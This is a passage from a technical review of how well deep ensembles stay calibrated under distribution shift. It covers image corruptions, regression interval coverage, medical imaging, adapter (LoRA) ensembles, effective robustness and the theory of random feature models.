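| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

The ensemble was the best calibrated on both clean and corrupted images, but its ECE grew almost thirtyfold, from 0.007 to 0.206. A user who had tested it only on clean images would have had no warning of this increase. The ensemble also lost its lead in accuracy, since dropout was about as accurate on the corrupted images.

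We can estimate average confidence from these figures. Models under heavy shift are usually overconfident on nearly all their predictions, and in that case average confidence is accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, the ensemble's average confidence fell by about 17 percentage points, from roughly 95% on clean images to about 78% on corrupted ones. That is a little under half of the 38-point fall in its accuracy. The single network lost a similar amount of accuracy, but its confidence fell by only about 9 points, from 97.5% to 88%, or about a quarter as much as its accuracy.

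The members' disagreement rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 on corrupted ones. Total entropy rose in similar proportion, from 0.136 to 0.593, so disagreement's share of the total only went from 27% to 30%. This fits Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement under shift mostly rises along with the members' own uncertainty. A user who watched the disagreement would have seen that something had changed, but could not have told from it that accuracy had fallen below 60%.

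### Prediction intervals on new data

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested whether 90% intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time when the data shift. They trained networks to estimate a single number from an image, adjusted each method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set that resembled the training data, and applied them unchanged to the test data. Each ensemble had five members, and each member predicted a mean and a variance. The table compares the ensembles with a single network of the same kind and with conformal prediction, a simpler method that finds the margin of error that holds for 90% of validation cases and puts it around every prediction.

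| Quantity estimated | Test data | Single network | Ensemble | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Different African countries | 84% | 87% | 87% |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | Full ventricles instead of contracted ones | 73% | 80% | 60% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other scans from the same collection | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Australian instead of Austrian images | 80% | 82% | 71% |
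| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Slides from another institution | 59% | 55% | 84% |
| Area of buildings, from aerial images | Rural Austria instead of two US cities | 70% | 81% | 64% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six datasets. Coverage was closest to 90% on the brain scans, where the shift was small because the researchers had split a single collection at random. Conformal prediction mathematically guarantees 90% coverage, but only if the validation and test data are exchangeable, and a shift violates that assumption.

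The ensemble covered more of the true values than the single network on four datasets, without relying on wider intervals. On the heart images, its intervals were about a fifth narrower on familiar data, yet they contained the true volume more often after the shift. The tissue slides were the exception. The ensemble missed 45% of the true values there, more than four times the intended rate, although its intervals on familiar slides were wider on average than the fixed margin. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this. However, an ensemble whose members predicted only a mean, so that its intervals came from their disagreement alone, covered 81% of the true values on the same slides. The variances that networks learned from one set of slides may therefore have transferred badly to another, and averaging five such estimates does not correct an error they share.

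Gustafsson and colleagues also made synthetic images of cells, which let them control the shift. With no shift, the ensemble's intervals covered 90% of the true cell counts. When they trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and gradually widened the test range, coverage fell at each step, reaching 59% on images with 1 to 200 cells. If the test counts are evenly spread and coverage stayed at 90% inside the training range, the intervals covered only about a quarter of the counts outside it.

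In this experiment, disagreement among the ensemble's members indicated that the data had changed but was poor at identifying the predictions whose intervals would miss the true value. The researchers had the system refuse inputs on which disagreement exceeded a threshold, which they set so that it would refuse 5% of the validation images. On the heart images it refused 31%, but coverage on the rest was 76%, lower than the 80% without refusals. Coverage also fell slightly on the wealth and skin data. It rose on the other three, by less than one percentage point for the brain scans and tissue slides and by about three for the aerial images, where the system refused 43% of its inputs.

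Coverage declined more gently in a recent scientific application. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to imitate a slow physics program that calculates how fast the plasma in a fusion device would drift out of position. The ensemble's 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the program's results for an existing device, Alcator C-Mod, and 86.8% for simulated operation of a newer one, SPARC. Coverage fell to 81.4% for the most elongated or highest-pressure SPARC plasmas, which they treat as an extrapolation region. The intervals were wider there but still missed 18.6% of the results, nearly twice the intended 10%.

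The training data included other cases from the same simulated library, so this was a milder test than a new hospital or continent. Disagreement was also more useful here, with an average error of 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. A controller could use disagreement to decide when to run the slow program instead, but Kumar and colleagues note that they have not measured how many dangerous cases this rule would catch.

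Intervals based only on disagreement among an ensemble's members can be too narrow even without a shift. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared an ensemble of ten networks with a dropout network for predicting how far a car bumper is pushed in during a crash. The ensemble was more accurate but had worse-calibrated intervals, while the dropout intervals contained every true value. The test covered only five simulated crashes, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. It does illustrate the general risk that the spread of the networks' predictions leaves out any error they all share.

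On tabular data, the choice of method may matter less. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that deep ensembles, dropout and BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights, tied on calibration on a small, shifted diabetes dataset. This result is no reason to expect a tie on images. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble was hardly better calibrated than a single network, with an ECE of 0.308 at the strongest corruption.

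### Medical images from another source

A new hospital can bring several shifts at once, such as different machines, different patients and a different mix of diseases. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to tell malignant thyroid nodules from benign ones. The ensemble's ECE was 0.014 on held-out images from the same dataset and 0.190 on a dataset from another source, with no settings changed. Its AUROC for separating malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

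Some of the lost calibration probably comes from the drop in the proportion of malignant nodules, from 71.5% in the original dataset to 38.4% in the new one. If malignant nodules looked the same in both datasets, and benign ones did too, then by Bayes' rule an image that justified an 80% probability of malignancy in the first dataset would justify only 50% in the second. All five members were trained on the first dataset, so they would all overestimate malignancy in the same way, and disagreement among them would not reveal the error.

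The system did refer more of the new images to a radiologist. It referred an image when its members disagreed too much or when the probability was neither high nor low, which happened for 31% of the original images and 84% of the new ones. Referral is much better for patients than a confident wrong answer, but the system would now save little work for a clinic that had planned for the original workload.

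Ensembles still tend to be the better choice on shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling improved calibration under real shifts across eight image tasks, including for networks trained from scratch. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) found better calibration with ensembles than with dropout alone when outlining tumours. Accuracy dropped sharply on an outside dataset, but uncertainty was higher where the outlines were less accurate.

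*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of work on signals such as heart and brain recordings, recommends deep ensembles with recalibration and names no method that consistently does better. It also found few direct comparisons, so the recommendation partly reflects how little the alternatives have been tested.

Calibration results on familiar data are a weak basis for choosing any method. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranks seven calibration methods on eight models that process medical images and text, once by ECE on familiar data and again by ECE on data from elsewhere. On images of diabetic eye disease, the two rankings were unrelated or tended to be opposite for most of the models. These models were not ensembles, but Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that better calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

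### Mild, medium and severe shift

Under a mild shift, which lowers accuracy by a few percentage points, an ensemble's confidence should be off by about two or three points on average. A single network with a well-chosen temperature may be as well calibrated, so the main benefit of the ensemble's extra computation is higher accuracy. Regression intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes may cover 85% to 89%.

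The case for an ensemble is strongest under a medium shift, where the model is clearly worse but still useful. At the median of the image corruptions, the ensemble's ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for a single network. A confidence threshold will still remove many mistakes, though it may reject a several times larger share of inputs than on familiar data. Intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes may cover only about 80%, which doubles the expected number of misses.

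Under a severe shift, where accuracy has fallen by a third or more, an ensemble is likely to be overconfident by 10 to 20 points, and its 90% intervals may contain the true value only 55% to 80% of the time. A large drop in average confidence then suggests an even larger drop in accuracy. On the most severely shifted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell about twice as much as average confidence, but that ratio comes from a single benchmark and doesn't justify correcting the probabilities.

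A user can find out which of these situations they are in by labelling a small random sample of the new data, but not from the ensemble's outputs alone. With 200 cases, the measured accuracy is usually within about seven points of the true accuracy, which is close enough to detect a gap like the one between 78% confidence and 57.5% accuracy.

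## Building an ensemble from pretrained networks

Ovadia and colleagues gave each member its own random starting weights. Most users now start from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a network already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own task. Members that start from the same checkpoint share what was learned in that earlier training, so if it causes errors in one member on shifted data, it may well cause errors in all of them.

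A small extension of the earlier formula for the Brier score shows what this can cost. Let W be the variance of the predictions among members fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and C the additional variance that comes from the choice of checkpoint. Let B be the score of an unlimited number of members from an unlimited number of equally good checkpoints. The average score of M members is then

B + C + W/M with one shared checkpoint, and

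B + (C + W)/M with a separate checkpoint for each member.

Suppose C is 0.06 and W is 0.02 on some shifted data. A single network scores B + 0.08 on average. Five members from one checkpoint score B + 0.064, and five from separate checkpoints score B + 0.016. Adding more members from the same checkpoint never removes the 0.06. The disagreement among those members reflects only W, so they can look far more certain than they should.

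### The options and their costs

| Members | Training | Storage and use | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training from scratch | M full training runs | M networks | Everything except the data and the design |
| One checkpoint, new last layers, all weights fine-tuned | M fine-tuning runs | M networks | Last layers, order of the data |
| One frozen checkpoint, new last layers only | M very small fits | Little more than one network | Last layers |
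| One frozen checkpoint, separate adapters | About M fine-tuning runs | Storage for little more than one network, but M sets of computations | Adapters and last layers |
| Several checkpoints | M fine-tuning runs | M networks | Pretraining as well as fine-tuning |

Training from scratch keeps the members independent but gives up the benefits of pretraining. For image classifiers, that loss usually outweighs the gain, since Roschewitz and colleagues got their best calibration overall from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pretrained for general use). Choosing among the options in the other four rows is harder.

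### Six real shifts

Seligmann and colleagues tested ensembles on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real use. One task, estimating the wealth of African regions from satellite images, used networks trained from scratch. The other five used fine-tuned networks:

- recognising 182 animal species at new camera sites
- classifying land use in satellite images from other years
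- identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, in new laboratory batches
- detecting toxic comments, scored on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy
- predicting the star ratings of product reviews by new reviewers.

For the three image tasks, the researchers used convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and gave each ensemble member a new random last layer. For the two text tasks, they added new classification layers to DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model. They compared ordinary networks with several Bayesian methods, including dropout, variational inference and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. They ran nearly all of these methods both alone and as ensembles, mostly of four or five members.

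The table compares single ordinary networks with ordinary deep ensembles on the shifted data. Average confidence is accuracy minus signed ECE.

| Task | Accuracy, single and ensemble | Signed ECE, single and ensemble | Average confidence, single and ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 70.8%, 75.2% | −0.140, −0.015 | 84.8%, 76.7% |
| Land use | 51.8%, 56.9% | −0.353, −0.128 | 87.1%, 69.7% |
| Cells | 8.3%, 12.2% | −0.262, −0.061 | 34.5%, 18.3% |
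| Comments (worst group) | 42.0%, 41.9% | −0.353, −0.349 | 77.3%, 76.8% |
| Reviews | 65.5%, 65.9% | −0.067, −0.058 | 72.2%, 71.7% |

On all three image tasks, the ensembles were more accurate and much less overconfident, even though their members started from the same pretrained checkpoint. The size of the calibration gain on the animal photographs is uncertain, because a reliability diagram in the same paper shows a single network with a signed ECE of only −0.046. On the wealth task, the ensemble's intervals were also less overconfident, but its gain in accuracy was within the noise.

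The ensembles barely helped on text, probably because their members made such similar predictions. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, and it equals that average only when they all favour the same class. Averaging lowered confidence by 17 percentage points on land use but by only about half a point on each text task (last column). The members on the text tasks must therefore have chosen the same class nearly every time, or differed only where they were almost undecided.

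Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text members started so close together that they all reached the same solution. This can't be the whole explanation, since the image members also shared a checkpoint. The researchers doubt that the training procedure was responsible, because the networks received similar numbers of updates, about 84,000 on the comments and 97,000 on the animal photographs. They blame the task and the network architecture instead. But the learning rate was three to ten times lower for text than for images. With Adam, the optimiser they used, the size of each update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the text networks may have moved less from their starting point. The researchers also caution that both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be limited to that architecture.

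Other methods did better on text, though each had a drawback. Variational inference on the last layers raised accuracy on the worst comment group to 53.7%. It took 1.8 times as long to train as a single network, compared with four times for the ensemble of four. But it was still overconfident by 0.36 on that group, and it raised the ECE on the reviews from 0.067 to 0.154. SWAG halved the overconfidence on the worst comment group but made the model underconfident by 0.15 over all comments.

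Ensembling did help one of these methods, the variational networks. On the reviews, an ensemble of five reduced ECE from 0.154 to 0.105 and had the best NLL of any method, 0.748 compared with 0.800 for the ordinary ensemble. Averaging text networks can therefore help, but the members need some source of variation besides the random seed.

Stein variational gradient descent trains several networks together and adds a force that pushes their weights apart. On the land-use task, it did no better than a single network. Seligmann and colleagues think the force probably pushed the networks away from the good solution that pretraining had provided.

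### When lower confidence makes calibration worse

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles are typically less confident than their members, but not necessarily better calibrated. Averaging usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence, and both changes increase signed ECE. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, as most networks are under shift, but worsens it if they are already well calibrated.

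In their results for CIFAR-10 images with the strongest corruption, for example, a single SWAG model had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 0.018. The ensemble was more accurate, at 72.8%, but its ECE was higher, at 0.082, because it was underconfident. NLL still improved, from 0.93 to 0.84. A user who looked only at ECE would have rejected the ensemble, even though it predicted better and a temperature below 1 could have corrected much of its underconfidence.

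### New last layers on a frozen network

The ensemble that requires the least compute leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only several new last layers. The network processes each input once, and every last layer receives the same features, so if clouds distort the features of a satellite image, the same distortion affects every member. Fitting a linear layer to fixed features is also a convex problem with no separate local solutions, so thorough training makes the members similar.

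In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested such ensembles on satellite images with simulated clouds, using 16 pretrained networks and four datasets. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the fifth. At the third level, the ECE of a single last layer averaged 0.40 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

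Ensembles of five last layers removed only part of this error, and the benefit was uneven. For the Prithvi-v2-300 network, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.009 at the first level and 0.026 at the third, but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Part of these differences may come from the optimiser, which was different for the ensemble members and the single last layer. A Gaussian process last layer roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

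### Separate adapters

Adapters change more of the network without requiring a full copy for each member. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix and x its input, member i computes

hᵢ = W₀x + BᵢAᵢx,

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the only new weights. If the layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W₀ contains 589,824 weights. With rank 8, Aᵢ is an 8 × 768 matrix and Bᵢ a 768 × 8 matrix, so together they contain 12,288, or about 2% as many. The features now differ between members, so a distorted image no longer has to affect them all in the same way.

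*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer et al., 2024) compared an ensemble of 16 adapter members with one of 16 fully fine-tuned members that started from the same checkpoint. The adapter ensemble had 1.12 times as many weights as a single network, while the full ensemble had 16 times as many. When making predictions, the adapter ensemble used 2.3 GB of memory instead of 22 GB and took 15 milliseconds per image instead of 83. Both ensembles took about 1,830 seconds per pass through the training data.

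The adapter members also disagreed about the class of skin lesion images more often than the fully fine-tuned members did, whose weights stayed close to the checkpoint. Because Aᵢ and Bᵢ started from random values, the adapters changed the network in almost unrelated directions. Disagreement was measured on in-distribution images, so the results are only indirect evidence about shifted ones.

The calibration results on familiar data show how much of the benefit came from averaging.

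| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Skin lesion accuracy | Skin lesion ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, fully fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.145 | 84.1% | 0.139 |
| Ensemble, fully fine-tuned | 79.8% | 0.100 | 85.8% | 0.105 |
| Single network with adapter | 79.6% | 0.014 | 83.2% | 0.085 |
| Adapter ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 88.0% | 0.037 |

On both datasets, one network with an adapter was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 fully fine-tuned networks, so much of the advantage of adapter ensembles comes from training fewer weights. On CIFAR-100 the adapter networks were underconfident, and averaging them made their ECE worse. On the skin lesion dataset they were overconfident, and averaging helped. Testing a single adapter before building an ensemble is therefore worthwhile. A low rank is preferable, since a single network with a rank-128 adapter, which added almost as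 many weights as the whole adapter ensemble, had an ECE of 0.080 on CIFAR-100.

Mühlematter and colleagues also tested the models on CIFAR images with 19 types of corruption at five strengths. They report that the adapter ensemble was more accurate than the other methods and kept a relatively low ECE even under strong corruption. This is the most direct evidence that adapter ensembles stay calibrated under shift, though the corruptions are artificial. Mühlematter and colleagues also suspect that ensembling may not improve calibration in very large networks the way it does in smaller ones.

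*ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the training required, by saving several adapters at different points of a single training run. The paper tests this on images of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops, where the network labels every pixel. It finds that the ensemble's calibration under shift is competitive with that of an ensemble that saved full copies of the network in the same way. Neither ensemble had separately trained members, so the result does not show how much disagreement between members is lost by using a single run.

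### Has the failure on text held up?

Later work on language models has mostly tried to get better uncertainty estimates from a single adapter by giving it a probability distribution over its weights. *C-LoRA* and *Bayesian-LoRA* are two examples.

*C-LoRA* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.12 on chemistry questions and 0.18 on physics questions for Llama 2 7B, after fine-tuning on a different set of questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) applied the C-LoRA method to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was higher, but so was ECE, at 0.26 on chemistry and 0.30 on physics. The papers' set-ups may differ, but users can't assume that a method's calibration under shift will carry over to another base model.

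*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.11 to 0.17 on computer science, law and health questions, and describes its results under shift as comparable to or better than those of ensembles that need much more compute. A less compute-intensive method that adds uncertainty estimates after training was better calibrated on familiar data and under small shifts.

Some evidence suggests that ensembles of text networks can help. Mühlematter and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Averaging eight members lowered ECE from 0.064 to 0.047 with full fine-tuning and from 0.059 to 0.038 with adapters. But these reviews were in-distribution, where even Seligmann and colleagues' ensemble improved ECE a little, from 0.049 to 0.040 on the product reviews.

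*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) provides the closest evidence on shifted text. It builds on the finding that, for many shifts, the agreement between pairs of networks falls along with their accuracy, so a user can estimate accuracy on new data without labels. This works only if the networks disagree enough on the new data. The study made members differ by giving each a new random last layer, a different order of the training data, or a different random subset of it. The table gives the average error of the resulting estimates, as a percentage of the true score.

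| Difference between members | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layers | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The image members were last layers trained on a frozen network, and the text members were fully fine-tuned language models from the GPT-2 and OPT families. When members differed only in the order or subset of their training data, they agreed almost as much on shifted data as on familiar data, although their accuracy had dropped. Starting each member with a different random last layer led to more suitable levels of disagreement. This is probably because brief training hardly changes a last layer in directions where the training features barely vary. If members start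 with different values, those differences remain in these directions and can make their predictions differ on shifted inputs.

Members fine-tuned from several base models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also showed the right pattern on text. When members had both new last layers and different base models, the error on the sentence pairs was only 2.9%. These results suggest that text networks can disagree usefully under shift, but they don't show whether the average of the members is calibrated. The DistilBERT members also had new classification layers, yet averaging them barely lowered their confidence.

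The failure on text is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. No one appears to have directly repeated Seligmann and colleagues' comparison using another text architecture. Until then, someone building a text classifier should not assume that an ensemble of fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint will be better calibrated under shift than a single copy.

### A check before paying for more members

A user can test this on their own task with four networks, two trained from each of two pretrained checkpoints. The user holds out some shifted data from training, such as the cases from one hospital or one year, and labels a few hundred of them. The four networks form two pairs that share a checkpoint and four pairs that do not.

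The first measurement, d, needs no labels. For each pair of members, it is the squared difference between their predicted probabilities, summed over the classes and averaged over the shifted inputs. Averaging the two members' predictions lowers the Brier score by exactly d/4 relative to the mean of their separate scores. Averaging five members of the same kind should lower it by about 0.4d. If d is 0.01 for members that start from the same pretrained network and 0.10 for members that start from separate ones, the five-member reductions would be about 0.004 and 0.04.

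The user can then use the labels to check whether both checkpoints are good enough to include, since averaging with a much worse network can hurt more than disagreement helps. The labels also show which mistakes the members share. If two members agree on 95% of the shifted inputs but one of them is right on only 60%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 35%. The user should also compare signed ECE before and after averaging, in case the members were already underconfident.

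If d is about the same for pairs that share a starting checkpoint and pairs that don't, members from one checkpoint are enough, and adapters may reduce the storage and compute they need. If only the pairs with a shared checkpoint make the same mistakes, adding a second checkpoint helps more than fine-tuning more members from the first. If all the pairs make the same mistakes, the cause may well be the fine-tuning data, which every member shares, and the money is better spent on labelling more varied examples.

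## Testing whether robustness exceeds what accuracy predicts

An ensemble that beats its members on shifted data may simply be a better classifier. Networks that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, so the fair comparison is with single networks that match the ensemble on familiar data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure for this. The evaluator plots shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for many single networks and fits a trend β, where β(a) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a network with in-distribution accuracy a. If a model's actual shifted accuracy is s, then

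effective robustness = s − β(a).

Suppose the trend is β(a) = 1.1a − 0.19 and the members of an ensemble lie on it, with 93% accuracy on clean images and 83.3% on shifted ones. The ensemble scores 95% and 85.6%, so it beats its members by 2.3 points on the shifted images. But the trend predicts 1.1 × 0.95 − 0.19 = 85.5% for a single network with 95% clean accuracy, so the ensemble's effective robustness is only 0.1 points. This difference may be due to chance, since an accuracy measured on 2,000 shifted images has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

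Taori and colleagues call the 2.3-point gain over the user's original model relative robustness. A method can have either kind of robustness without the other. In a test with video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The ensemble in the example has relative robustness without effective robustness, and most users would prefer it.

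### Fitting the trend

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted the trend only to the 78 standard ones, which had neither extra training data nor special robustness training. They first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where one more point removes a large share of the remaining errors. On ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating the original collection procedure, a straight line explained practically all the variation between standard models. On ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, the trend bends at the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, because weaker networks are close to chance and stronger ones improve steeply.

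Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that did not always help. A network trained on a billion Instagram photographs was 1.5 points above the ImageNetV2 line, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google was 0.2 points below. An ensemble fine-tuned from a large pretrained checkpoint should therefore be compared with single networks that had the same pretraining. If it lies above a line fitted to networks trained from scratch, the pretraining data may be the reason.

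An evaluator can use smaller networks and early checkpoints for many of the points needed to fit the line, instead of training dozens of full-size networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the same relationship between clean and shifted accuracy holds across architectures, training settings, training set sizes and lengths of training. They also found that the relationship is weaker for some shifts, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, and some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. Where single networks with the same clean accuracy differ widely on the shifted data, a model's distance from the line is weak evidence of extra robustness.

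Most published comparisons of ensembles omit the trend line relating accuracy under shift to clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zamyatin and colleagues, for example, the ensemble led the single network by 1.1 points on clean images and by 1.7 points under the strongest corruption. If accuracy under that corruption typically rises by 1.5 points or more per point of clean accuracy, the ensemble's higher clean accuracy predicts nearly all of the 1.7-point lead.

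### Ensembles on the single-network line

Abe and colleagues applied the test to deep ensembles. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs from Miller and colleagues and the 78 standard ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues, and trained more networks with five seeds per design. They formed five ensembles of four for each design by leaving out one seed at a time. They extended the test from accuracy to scores that depend on the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for these scores, so a robust ensemble would lie below the line.

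Ensembling improved error rate, NLL and Brier score, but the ensembles stayed on the single-network trend for each metric. Abe and colleagues then built more varied ensembles by sorting the networks into groups of similar clean accuracy and drawing four at random from each group, so one ensemble could contain several architectures. These ensembles also lay on the trend, as did Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that imitate an ensemble with one network. Under the strongest artificial corruptions, the single networks no longer formed a clear trend, but the ensembles were scattered over the same region as the single networks.

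How much this proves about calibration is less certain. Abe and colleagues found little relation between a single network's ECE on familiar data and its ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend to compare ensembles with. They used a squared version instead,

√( Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) (accⱼ − confⱼ)² ),

which is closely related to the reliability term of the Brier score. The table gives R² for their single networks, the share of the variation in the shifted score that the in-distribution score explains. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

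| Measure | CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.883 | 0.994 |
| NLL | 0.864 | 0.984 |
| Brier score | 0.890 | 0.985 |
| Squared calibration error (root) | 0.632 | 0.090 |

For accuracy and the two proper scores the trend is tight enough that an ensemble with a real advantage should stand out. For calibration on ImageNet there is hardly a trend at all, because the networks split into two groups by architecture, one well calibrated under shift and the other badly. Finding ensembles among them is weak evidence. There is also an exception in the ensembles' favour. On CIFAR-10.1, a repeat collection of CIFAR-10 test images, they had somewhat lower ECE than single networks with the same ECE on familiar data. (The regression figures that Abe and colleagues print for CIFAR-10.1 are identical to those for CINIC-10, presumably a copying error, so only the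 plots count as evidence for that dataset.)

The conclusion is therefore firm for accuracy and overall probability scores on natural image shifts, but tentative for calibration alone. It applies only to ensembles made up entirely of ordinary networks. An ensemble may well rise above the line if one of its members is already above it, as in the ensembles of standard and robust networks that Ananya Kumar and colleagues built.

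### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

The usual explanation for the robustness of ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. If disagreement provides information about the shift beyond the members' individual uncertainty, it should be higher on shifted inputs than on familiar ones even when that individual uncertainty is the same. This is mathematically possible because members that are each 99% certain can predict the same class or different ones.

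Abe and colleagues tested this with ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles of five members each. For each image, they computed the members' average uncertainty and the variance between their predictions. They then fitted curves for the expected variance at each level of uncertainty, one for familiar images and one for shifted images. In their main examples, the two curves differed by about 1%. In most other cases, the difference was a few percent or not statistically significant. Variance rose sizeably under shift for a few combinations of network and corruption, such as one DenseNet ensemble under the strongest Gaussian noise, but these increases were not consistent across networks and corruptions.

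For contrast, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its variance was much higher between −5 and 0 than inside the training range, even at the same level of noise. A deep ensemble did not behave this way on shifted images. Its total uncertainty still rises under shift, which is useful. But the rise starts with the individual members becoming less certain, which can also happen in a single network.

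### Two tests with a larger network

Averaging improves the Brier score most on the inputs where the members disagree most. To test whether a larger network improves on the same inputs, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network of a similar design that was four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the shifted CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they computed how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

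Those figures are less striking than they look, because both gains are measured from the same small network. Images it got badly wrong are easy to improve on by any method, and even if the three models' scores were unrelated and equally spread, the two gains would have a correlation of 0.5. The controls are more informative, because they show that the ensemble and the large network were about as similar in their gains as two large networks, or two ensembles, with matching performance. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement mainly marks the inputs on which a bigger network would do better.

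Ovadia and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite result earlier. To check whether their ensembles did well only because of their extra weights, they doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network, with and without dropout. At medium and strong shift, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals, while the ensemble was better on both counts.

The experiments answer different questions. Ovadia and colleagues increased a network's size and found that its performance under shift stayed the same. Abe and colleagues looked for a network whose performance matched the ensemble's and found that it also behaved like the ensemble under shift. A wider network that is no more accurate on shifted data doesn't match the ensemble's performance, so it doesn't count against the second result. The wider network was also smaller than the ensemble, because doubling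 the filters multiplies a convolutional layer's weights by about four, while a ten-member ensemble has ten times the weights of a single network.

The older result suggests that someone with a trained network and spare computing power may not benefit from widening it, but will almost certainly benefit from training more copies. Abe and colleagues agree that finding a single network as good as an ensemble is not always easy. But someone who already has such a network should not expect an ensemble of smaller networks to be more accurate under shift.

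Neither study settles whether ensembles are better calibrated under strong shift than their accuracy predicts. The temperature-scaled network of Ovadia and colleagues was better calibrated than the ensemble under mild corruption but not under strong corruption. This looks like an advantage of ensembles that in-distribution calibration does not predict, but the network was also less accurate than the ensemble. The decisive test, which neither study reports, would take a single network as accurate as the ensemble, tune the temperature of both on uncorrupted data, and compare their calibration on heavily corrupted images.

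### Theory and possible exceptions

In the main follow-up, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer learns. When such a model has more random features than training examples, it can fit the training data exactly, as large neural networks usually can. They proved that in this regime, the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model at every input, shifted or not.

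It also gives disagreement a precise meaning. If h(x) is the prediction of one member and h∞(x) that of the infinitely wide model, the members' average is h∞(x), so their variance is

Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²].

The variance is the expected squared change in the prediction if the model became infinitely wide. Averaging M members divides it by M, and making a single model M times as wide divides it by roughly the same factor, so the ensemble and the wider model perform alike when they have the same total number of features. If the features followed a normal distribution, the variance would also be proportional to a Gaussian process's uncertainty and would depend on the training data in the same way. With ReLU features, which are common in neural networks, the variance differed substantially from that uncertainty.

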